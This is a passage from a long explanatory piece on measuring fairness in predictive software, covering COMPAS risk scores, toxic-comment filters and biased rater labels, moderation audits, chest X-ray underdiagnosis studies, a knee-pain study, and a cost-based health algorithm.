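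This supports Northpointe less than it may seem to, because the company relied on predictive parity, which the coins also fail. Calibration is also not enough by itself, since giving everyone the same score can satisfy it. COMPAS also had trouble with calibration between men and women. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who took the rating at face value would have overestimated the risk those women posed. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

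Hedden shows that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates, which is compatible with Hellman's claim that unequal error rates are grounds for suspicion. Hedden's coin case also leaves out the reasons for suspicion, because people were assigned to rooms at random, the markings were accurate, and no past injustice had biased the coins. In Broward, an evaluator who finds unequal error rates has to ask how the defendants' chances of arrest came to differ and how well the records measure those chances.

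### Different causes behind the same statistics

An evaluator can't answer those questions from a score's error rates, precision or calibration, however much data they have. Hardt and colleagues proved this by constructing two situations that look different in terms of fairness but produce exactly the same statistics.

In Hardt and colleagues' Scenario I, one feature, such as the language a person speaks at home, is a stand-in for group membership and adds no information about the outcome once the group is known. Another feature, such as criminal history, is related to the group only through the outcome. The most accurate score adds the two together, so people with the same criminal history get different scores if they belong to different groups, which Hardt and colleagues say seems to be profiling. The score based on criminal history alone satisfies equalised odds.

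In Scenario II there is a single feature, such as income. It differs between the groups and directly affects the outcome, and once income is known, the group makes no difference to the outcome. The most accurate score is income itself, which doesn't seem directly discriminatory, but it fails equalised odds. To pass, the score has to subtract from income an amount that depends on the person's group.

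To make the two match, Hardt and colleagues give the group A and the outcome Y the values +1 and −1. In Scenario I, the probability that Y is +1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−2A)), or about 88% in one group and 12% in the other. The criminal history feature is Y plus normal noise with variance 1, and the most accurate score R is A plus that feature. Within a group, R is therefore a mixture of two bell curves centred on A + 1 and A − 1, in proportions set by the group's base rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Y is +1 for someone with score R is 1 / (1 + e^(−2R)), whichever group they are in.

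Scenario II reverses the order. Income is drawn from exactly that mixture of bell curves and then determines the outcome, with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × income)). The score is income, so group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution as before, and any test that uses only those three quantities must give the same result for both scenarios. In each scenario, the most accurate score means the same thing in both groups but fails equalised odds, while the corrected score satisfies equalised odds but does not mean the same thing in both groups. Access to the features helps little unless the evaluator knows what they represent, because the numbers alone are consistent with either causal explanation.

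The same doubt applies to the Broward table. It could have come from a tool that indirectly raised people's scores because of their race, or from one that relied on facts that really do affect risk. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know what the questions measure and how the software weights the answers. According to ProPublica, Northpointe disclosed that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but kept the calculations secret as proprietary.

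## Toxic-comment filters: when the human labels are biased

Broward County's reference labels came from arrest records. No such record exists of whether a comment was toxic, so developers of comment filters pay raters to decide. They often use the ratings both to train the filter and to test it, so a bias in the raters' judgement can affect both the filter and the test that should catch it.

The best-documented case began with a different fault, which was that software gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain groups. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, had trained the software to score each comment between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's slides for the Data Council conference list examples from early versions. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting scored 0.82, a remark that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation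 scored 0.52, and a definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, each labelled by raters as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. The raters may have judged all of these correctly, but because people mostly used the word in insults, the filter learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

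### Measuring the spread across identity terms

Jigsaw did not know who had written or read the comments, so it defined the groups in its test by the people mentioned. The researchers inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences to produce 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. For example, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. Because the template determines the correct answer in advance, no rater's bias can affect the test.

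Dixon and colleagues then adapted equalised odds to many groups. They chose the threshold at which the filter's false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. They then took the absolute difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, added up these differences, and did the same for false negatives. If both sums were zero, every term would have the same error rates.

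To repair the filter, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that comments containing each term would be toxic about as often as comments in the whole dataset. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 passages picked at random. They trained each version ten times.

| Sum of distances across terms | Original filter | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
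|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

These totals presumably cover all ten training runs, because a sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51 when the rates are fractions. If so, the average term's false positive rate was about 14.5 points from the overall rate before the repair and 10.4 points afterwards. The repair reduced the spread but left most of it in place, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

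For a similar filter, Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) recommends comparing only false positive rates, and calls this "equality of opportunity". Hardt and colleagues used that name for equal true positive rates, which is the same thing if safe comments are treated as the positive class.

### Why one threshold was not enough

Jigsaw's public service, Perspective, scores comments, and each website decides which ones to remove. Suppose 100 harmless comments mention group A and 100 mention group B. In each set, 80 comments score 0.1. The other 20 score 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. A site that removes everything above 0.5 wrongly removes 20% of A's comments and none of B's. With a threshold of 0.3, it removes 20% of both, and with a threshold of 0.7, it removes none of either. The same scores can therefore produce a gap of 20 percentage points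 or no gap, depending on the threshold.

Some sites use no threshold. Dixon and colleagues describe one that reviews every comment before publication, highest scores first. Comments containing "gay" might appear sooner there, so the same fault would disadvantage everyone else.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore replaced error rates with measures that need no threshold. Most of these build on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the filter ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Their earlier attempt at a single figure per group had turned out to shift with the group's base rate, so they split it into three:

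- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the group. A low value means that the filter can't tell them apart.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value means that the group will suffer false positives at many thresholds.
- **BNSP AUC** compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. A low value points to false negatives.

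They also defined an average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is the probability that a comment mentioning the group scores higher than one that doesn't, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero if the false positive rates match at every threshold. The gap for toxic comments is defined the same way, with true positive rates in place of false positive rates.

Borkan and colleagues used the template sentences to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one that Jigsaw had trained on additional data to reduce bias.

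| Term | BPSN AUC, first → later | Subgroup AUC, first → later | Gap for harmless comments, first → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.41 → 0.32 |

The first model scored a toxic sentence without the word "homosexual" above a harmless sentence containing it only 43% of the time. Among sentences that all contained the word, the same model separated toxic from harmless almost perfectly, so testing each group on its own would not have revealed the problem. The repair was partial, as the last column shows. Harmless sentences containing "gay" still scored above nearly all other harmless sentences, but by a smaller margin, so fewer of them scored above toxic ones.

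These measures can miss bias too. If a group's scores have the same average as everyone else's but are more spread out, every measure can look perfect, even though a high threshold would catch some of that group's harmless comments and nobody else's. A site still has to check the error rates at the threshold it uses.

Template sentences are also much simpler than what people write. Borkan and colleagues assembled 1.8 million real comments, which crowd raters labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, raters also answered questions such as which genders or religions the comment referred to, so people supplied both the reference labels and the group labels. The real comments revealed more bias than the templates had. The filters' scores were skewed most towards toxicity for comments about black, gay and Jewish people. The repair improved results much more for short comments than for long ones.

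Raters called 8% of comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality and 21% of those that mentioned transgender people. The higher rates may reflect how often people attack these groups online, or how readily raters see toxicity in any comment that mentions them. Borkan and colleagues assumed that the labels were reliable, partly because several people had rated each comment. Using several raters cancels out individual carelessness, but not a misreading that most of them share.

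### Dialect and the raters' labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found signs that harmless comments in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans though not exclusive to them, are misread as toxic. The toxicity-scoring tool Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, a score of 95%.

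"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Twitter accounts don't state the author's race, so the study estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

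The correlations show a pattern that a filter could learn from the labels, but they don't prove that the raters were wrong. The smaller collection started from a search for words in a hate-speech lexicon, which may have picked up different kinds of tweet in each dialect. Sap and colleagues trained a filter on each collection to see whether it would learn the pattern.

| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
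|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: not labelled offensive, but marked offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger collection: not labelled abusive, but marked abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but marked as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The filter trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, but its false positive rate was five times as high for AAE tweets. This can happen when raters have labelled most of a group's tweets offensive, because a filter that marks nearly all of them offensive will usually agree with the raters. On the larger collection, the errors for white-aligned tweets tended to be offensive tweets that the filter let through.

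The researchers also ran the filters on tweets without toxicity labels and compared the share marked toxic in each group, as demographic parity does. In a set of 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race, the filter trained on the smaller collection gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% of being "offensive", against 13.5% for tweets by white authors. This comparison avoids the raters' labels but assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it.

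Their most direct evidence about raters is an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They drew 1,351 tweets from the two collections and collected five ratings of each under three conditions, with different workers for each condition. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect and were told to treat dialect as a proxy for the author's race. The rest were prompted to think about the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. All workers answered whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

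Workers who saw only the tweet judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers, compared with 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for those prompted about race. The share who were offended themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race prompt, while the smaller drop with the dialect prompt was not statistically significant.

So the same words received different labels depending on a line of context, and a filter's measured error rates would have changed with them. The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white, and a pool with a different make-up might have answered differently from the start.

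Raters can also be too lenient towards attacks on a group. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 American adults to rate the competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, then to label posts that mentioned those groups. Each extra point of perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate-speech labels for posts about the group. The effect is small, but it means the labels give somewhat less protection to groups seen as less competent.

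### How biased labels distort the error rates

The effect of biased labels on a fairness test depends on whether the filter makes the same mistakes as the raters. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 comments, and in each group 200 are toxic and 800 are harmless. The raters label all of B's comments correctly. They also label all 200 of A's toxic comments correctly, but they wrongly label 10% of A's harmless comments as toxic. Group A therefore has 280 comments labelled toxic, 80 of them wrongly, and 720 labelled harmless.

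Suppose a filter catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups, and its errors are independent of the raters' errors. Among group A's 280 comments labelled toxic, it flags 160 of the 200 that are toxic and 8 of the 80 that aren't. Its measured true positive rate is therefore 168/280, or 60%, for group A, compared with 160/200, or 80%, for group B. The filter fails equalised odds by 20 percentage points even though it treats the two groups identically.

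A developer who trusted the labels would conclude that the filter was missing toxic comments in group A, and would lower A's threshold. To reach a measured true positive rate of 80%, the filter would have to flag 224 of the 280 comments. Even if it caught all 200 toxic ones, it would also have to flag 24 of the 80 mislabelled ones, or 30%. If it flagged A's other harmless comments equally often, this attempt at fairness would raise its actual false positive rate for group A from 10% to at least 30%.

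A filter that has learned to copy the raters exactly flags all 280 of group A's comments labelled toxic and all 200 of group B's. Measured against those labels, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. But it removes 80 harmless comments from group A, 10% of the total, and none from group B.

| | Group A, measured | Group A, true | Group B, measured and true |
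|---|---|---|---|
| Independent filter: true positive rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Independent filter: false positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Copying filter: true positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying filter: false positive rate | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Checking demographic parity would at least show that the copying filter flags 28% of A's comments and 20% of B's. But an evaluator who did not know that the two groups' comments were equally toxic could not tell whether the 8-point gap was a fault.

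Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derived a formula for filters that learn from biased labels. Let ε⁻ be the share of a group's harmless comments that raters call toxic, and ε⁺ the share of its toxic comments that they call harmless. Let TPRₘ and FPRₘ be the rates measured against the raters' labels. The true rates in that group are then

TPR = (1 − ε⁺) × TPRₘ + ε⁺ × FPRₘ

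FPR = ε⁻ × TPRₘ + (1 − ε⁻) × FPRₘ

The equation for FPR is a weighted average. A share ε⁻ of the harmless comments have a toxic label, and the filter flags those as often as it flags anything with that label. The rest have a harmless label, and it flags them at the lower rate. If the filter satisfies equalised odds on the labels, TPRₘ and FPRₘ are the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives the size of the hidden gap:

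|FPR_A − FPR_B| = |TPRₘ − FPRₘ| × |ε⁻_A − ε⁻_B|

For the copying filter, this is (100% − 0%) × 10%, or 10 points. For a less accurate copy, with measured true and false positive rates of 80% and 10% in both groups, the test would miss a gap of 7 points, because the actual false positive rate would be 17% for group A and 10% for group B. The better a filter reproduces biased labels, the larger the gap that the test misses.

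The formula assumes that, once the rater's label is known, the truth about the comment makes no further difference to what the filter does. This is reasonable for a filter trained only on those labels, but it is false for the independent filter, whose true positive rate for group A the formula would wrongly give as 60%. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how often the raters err and how the filter's errors relate to theirs. Sap and colleagues trained their filters on the labels used to test them, so those filters were probably closer to the copying filter. If so, the 46.3% leaves out any harmless AAE tweets that raters had also called offensive.

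Wang and colleagues also tried the developer's repair on real data. In a standard dataset for predicting income, they flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and trained a model to have equal true positive rates for men and women. The false positive rate rose from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women. Accuracy for men, whose labels were unchanged, fell from 80% to 73%.

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, acknowledge that equalised odds can mislead when the labels are biased. For their experiments, they chose data whose labels they regarded as true, including whether a defendant reoffended within two years. Such a label can also depend on whom the police catch, as with the arrest records in Broward.

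### Merging several raters' labels

Evaluators usually collect several ratings of each comment and merge them, most often by majority vote. Whether this removes a bias depends on how many of the raters share it. Suppose each rater independently has a 30% chance of calling a harmless comment toxic. The majority will call it toxic 16% of the time with five raters, but only about 2% of the time with 25. If the comment is in a dialect that most raters misread, so that each has a 60% chance of calling it toxic, the figures are 68% and 85%, and adding raters makes the wrong label more likely.

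Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that, with enough reliable raters, the gap between groups in the merged labels converges quickly to the gap in the true labels. The share of reliable raters needed depends on their accuracy. If they are right at least 80% of the time for both groups and the other raters might always be wrong, the reliable ones must make up more than 62.5% of the pool. In small crowds whose biases point the same way, the upper limit on the merged gap grows with the square root of the number of raters, though the actual gap may be much smaller.

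Lazier, Thirumuruganathan and Anahideh (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, measured the effect on the crowd predictions that Dressel and Farid had collected about 1,000 Broward defendants and on crowd labels for 14,000 of Jigsaw's comments. They compared majority voting with two methods that estimate each rater's reliability and give more weight to the more reliable raters.

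| Merging method | Defendants: accuracy | Defendants: equalised odds gap | Comments: accuracy | Comments: equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.8% | 12.0 points | 92% | 1.6 points |
| Dawid–Skene | 66.3% | 13.6 points | 93% | 5.1 points |
| Learning from Crowds | 66.4% | 14.2 points | 95% | 6.0 points |

The more elaborate methods were slightly more accurate and slightly less fair on both datasets. For the defendants, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The reference answers for the comments presumably came from raters too. If so, the comment half of the table shows agreement between two sets of opinions and cannot reveal a bias they share.

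Discarding the unfair raters did not work either. Many of them were accurate, so overall accuracy fell, and some items lost all their raters. Unfair raters are also hard to identify. Each person in the Broward study judged only 50 defendants, about a dozen or fewer for each combination of race and outcome. With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 points.

Singer and colleagues propose adjusting the merged labels until the groups satisfy demographic parity within a chosen tolerance. They prefer that criterion because it requires no true labels. This could do harm when the labels are for toxic comments, because if people attack some groups more often than others, the shares of toxic labels can match only if some labels are wrong.

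### Moderation services and language models since 2025

The early faults persist in commercial moderation services. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, using five million queries drawn from four datasets. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech), slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that uses coded language in place of slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

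LGBTQIA+ people therefore faced both kinds of error. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because reducing one kind would increase the other. The average odds difference could be near zero for such a service, because opposite gaps cancel. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers to give better guidance on setting thresholds and to be more open about their services' limits.

An audit's result also depends on what its test set contains. Hartmann and colleagues note that an earlier set of tests, HateCheck, found no systematic bias in Perspective against particular target groups. Those tests did not include coded hate speech or dialect.

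Moderators increasingly use general-purpose language models, which can score a comment from a written instruction without training on labelled comments. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, test these models with templates descended from Jigsaw's. They insert different groups into a sentence such as "___ should not be allowed to live here", ask the model for the probability that each version is hate speech, and calculate how much the answers vary. The test needs no raters because it only checks whether changing the group, and nothing else, changes the score.

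In the paper's example, the model gives a toxicity score of 0.88 when the sentence is about Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would remove the versions about Black people and immigrants but keep the one about white people. When a combined risk score reaches 0.35, the method sends the model a second prompt, after which the scores become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. But by the paper's formula, the variation in this example adds only about 0.013 to the risk score. The method would never send the second prompt unless the model's scores also varied greatly from one sentence to another.

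The prompt also includes an instruction to keep the scores for the different groups within 0.02 of each other, so the measured variation is almost guaranteed to fall, whether or not the scores improve. A model that gave all three versions of the sentence 0.05 would show no variation, and the site would publish all three.

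## X-ray readers: when experts and patients give different labels

Toxicity labels came mostly from crowdworkers, but developers have built large medical datasets on radiologists' readings of X-rays, which are often the best record of what the images show. But a radiologist can miss a disease, and may miss it more often in some groups of patients than in others. The result of a fairness test then depends on whether it uses the radiologist's account of the patient's health or the patient's own.

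### Patients wrongly marked healthy

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied software that predicts diseases from chest X-rays. They used three public collections with 707,626 images in total: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health.

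The labels came from reports radiologists wrote while treating the patients. For the Boston and California images, language-processing software searched each report and marked every disease on a list as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The researchers counted everything except "positive" as negative and labelled an image "no finding" if no disease was positive, so an image could get that label even if its report raised the possibility of a disease.

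Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on these labels and compared the false positive rate for "no finding" across groups, which they call the underdiagnosis rate. "Positive" here means healthy, so this is the share of patients with a disease in their report whom the network marked as healthy. They chose it because a hospital might use such software to decide whom a doctor sees first. A sick patient marked healthy may then wait, while one given the wrong diagnosis still gets attention.

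In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained the same kind of network on the Boston images. They found that, among patients with a disease, it wrongly marked 25% of Black patients, 19% of white patients and 17% of Asian patients as healthy. The gap between women and men was only two percentage points. Age made the most difference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

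A different metric reversed some of these results. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated what share of patients marked healthy were ill, and this share was lower for women than men and for younger patients than older ones. The figures from Glocker and colleagues show the same pattern for race, implying that about 64% of the Black patients marked healthy had a clear report, against 61% of the white patients. As in Broward County, the group with the worse false positive rate had slightly better precision because its base rate was higher.

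### Was it the model or the patients?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not show whether the networks were biased. One objection was that the groups contain different patients. In the California data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 and 14% to 21% of women under 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race.

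A network can learn from such data that a young-looking chest is more often healthy. It then gives young patients higher "healthy" scores whether or not they are ill. With one threshold for everyone, this raises both their true positive rate and their false positive rate for the "healthy" label. The Boston figures fit this account. Black patients there were about five years younger than white patients on average, and the network correctly recognised 80% of the Black patients with a clear report, compared with 75% of the white ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, and took this as evidence of selective bias rather than random error. A difference in age or base rates could produce the same pattern.

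The other objection concerned the labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that doctors already underdiagnose some groups, but they drew their test images at random from the same collections as their training images, so both sets of labels would contain the doctors' mistakes. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill and the radiologists miss 100 of them. The underdiagnosis rate covers only the 600 whose reports name a disease, so it leaves out the 100 missed patients. A network that copied the radiologists would appear to make no errors, while a better one that also spotted all 100 would appear to overdiagnose, with a false negative rate for "no finding" of 100/400, or 25%.

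Even the step from report to label is unreliable. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison of some CheXpert labels with radiologists' own annotations, in which the F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. (F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

Glocker and colleagues, a team that included all three critics, then tested the first objection. They set a single threshold so that the network marked 20% of all patients with a disease as healthy. They measured error rates on the original test images, then drew new test sets from the same images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and base rate.

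| Black / white patients | Original test images | Resampled test images |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, "no finding": false positive rate | 25% / 19% | 21% / 20% |
| Boston, "no finding": true positive rate | 80% / 75% | 77% / 74% |
| California, "no finding": false positive rate | 23% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Boston, pleural effusion: true positive rate | 79% / 84% | 80% / 85% |
| California, pleural effusion: true positive rate | 71% / 77% | 72% / 78% |

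The underdiagnosis gap for "no finding" disappeared in the California data and shrank from six points to one in the Boston data. The gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, did not change. In California the network missed 28% of the effusions in Black patients and 22% of those in white patients even after resampling. So the critics' explanation accounts for most of the racial gap in the original headline measure, but it does not explain the underdiagnosis of effusion in their own experiment.

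Resampling can also miss labelling errors, because the base rates come from the same reports. In the Boston test set, 36% of images from Black patients were labelled "no finding", compared with 29% of images from white patients. If radiologists overlooked disease more often in Black patients, some of that difference would be underdiagnosis, and equalising the base rates would hide it. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that resampling cannot correct wrong labels, and that only careful relabelling of the images could.

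They also trained on one hospital's images and tested on the other's. A network trained in California still had false positive rates of 25% for Black patients and 19% for white patients in Boston. They concluded that the gaps might come more from the make-up of the test images than from bias in the network. But the same result would follow if radiologists at both hospitals tended to overlook the same things.

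How each hospital gathered its images also matters. The pattern changed in the NIH data, where men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The over-80 group was very small, and the NIH hospital admits people because they have an illness that its researchers are studying. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by largely the same team as the underdiagnosis paper, warned that the Boston images came from an emergency department and that labels taken from reports were at best "silver", not gold-standard.

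In a second published critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also objected that other differences between patients could affect the comparison. According to The Pathologist, a trade magazine, Seyyed-Kalantari's team accepted several of the critics' points, including those about base rates and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the systems.

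The two sides disagree partly about why a gap matters. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease is rarer in one group, because a sick patient who is sent home is harmed just as much if their group is healthier overall. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm may be the same, but want to know what causes the gap because the cause determines the remedy. Separate thresholds or reweighted training data can correct for differences in the mix of patients, but not for wrong diagnoses in the labels.

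Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out three problems with using a separate threshold for each group. The hospital must know each patient's group, thresholds for small groups are unreliable, and equalising underdiagnosis alone may create a large gap in overdiagnosis.

### Asking patients about their pain

In the chest X-ray dispute, there was no second source of labels that did not depend on radiologists. For knee pain there is one, because patients can say how much it hurts. In 2021 Emma Pierson of Stanford University and four colleagues used these labels to investigate why Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis, a joint disease, than other patients do.

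Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, which would call for different treatment. The other is that it comes from something in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

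Pierson's team used data on 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Over four years, the participants had repeated knee X-rays and answered questions about pain in each knee. Their answers were scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average, and the median Black patient reported more pain than 75% of the other patients.

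The team trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray, with images from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 1,295 others. The network never received the patient's race. To find out how much of the gap each measure of severity explained, the researchers fitted this equation:

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity

Here b is the difference in pain between Black and other patients whose knees look equally bad. When the researchers left severity out, b was 10.6 points. It fell to 9.7 points when they measured severity with the radiologists' grade, which explained 9% of the gap, and to 6.1 points when they used the network's prediction, which explained 43%. They did the same for income and education.

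| Pain gap by | Size of gap | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Income (under $50,000 a year) | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Education (no college degree) | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The 95% intervals for race do not overlap, at 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, which it could not have done just by recognising race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers also trained a version without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients reduced it 4.9 times as much on average, so having Black patients in the training data helped a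 good deal.

Software that perfectly reproduced the radiologists' grades would satisfy equalised odds when measured against those grades, just as the comment filter that copied its raters did. Every painful knee with a low grade would count as a true negative.

In its analysis of knee replacement, the team counted a knee as a likely candidate for surgery if the patient had severe pain and a grade of 3 or more. Among Black patients, 11% of knees met both conditions, and another 51% were severely painful but graded below 3. With severe pain as the reference label, the grade therefore caught 11 of every 62 severely painful knees, a true positive rate of about 18%. The network's measure, with its threshold set to mark the same number of knees as severe overall, caught 22 of the 62, or 35%.

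An equalised odds test against the grades would have counted many of those additional knees as false positives. The patients with severe pain, a high network score and a low grade were more likely to be Black, so the network would probably have had a higher false positive rate for Black patients and failed the test for detecting what the scale had missed. An evaluator could avoid this only with the patients' own answers about their pain, and most medical datasets have no equivalent.

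Pain is also an imperfect label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and nobody knows which features of the knee it used. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, and some of it may come from outside the knee. If so, an equalised odds test against reported pain would count the software as wrong for missing something that no X-ray shows. The researchers also call their analysis of access to surgery speculative, because they did not observe how doctors decided whom to operate on or whether more operations would have helped.

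*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, an ethics paper, describes the study as novel because the study's researchers built an algorithm to remedy a health disparity. Most fairness research looks for disparities that an algorithm has caused.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

The choice of label can also reverse the result of a calibration test. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The software scored each patient's expected needs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th.

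The software had learned to predict the cost of each patient's care. It was fair by that measure, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. The researchers then compared the scores with patients' actual health, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

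The two results are compatible because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more. The software treated low spending as a sign of good health, although sick people who seldom see a doctor also cost little.

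Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that the researchers cut the bias by 84% by retraining the algorithm on health data instead of insurance claims. The number of chronic conditions in Black patients that the score failed to reflect fell from nearly 50,000 to under 8,000.

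### Closing a gap at one hospital

A gap that a developer has closed may reappear when another hospital uses the software. Yang and colleagues investigated this by training 3,456 networks on the Boston images to detect "no finding", pleural effusion, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Some used ordinary training, while others used methods designed to make error rates more equal, such as giving more weight to small groups or removing information about the patient's group from the network's internal features.

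In Boston, ordinary training to detect enlarged hearts left a 20-point gap in false negative rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and the better of these methods closed it with little loss of overall accuracy. But for the "no finding" label, the fairer a network's error rates were, the more its calibration tended to differ between groups, as one would expect from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

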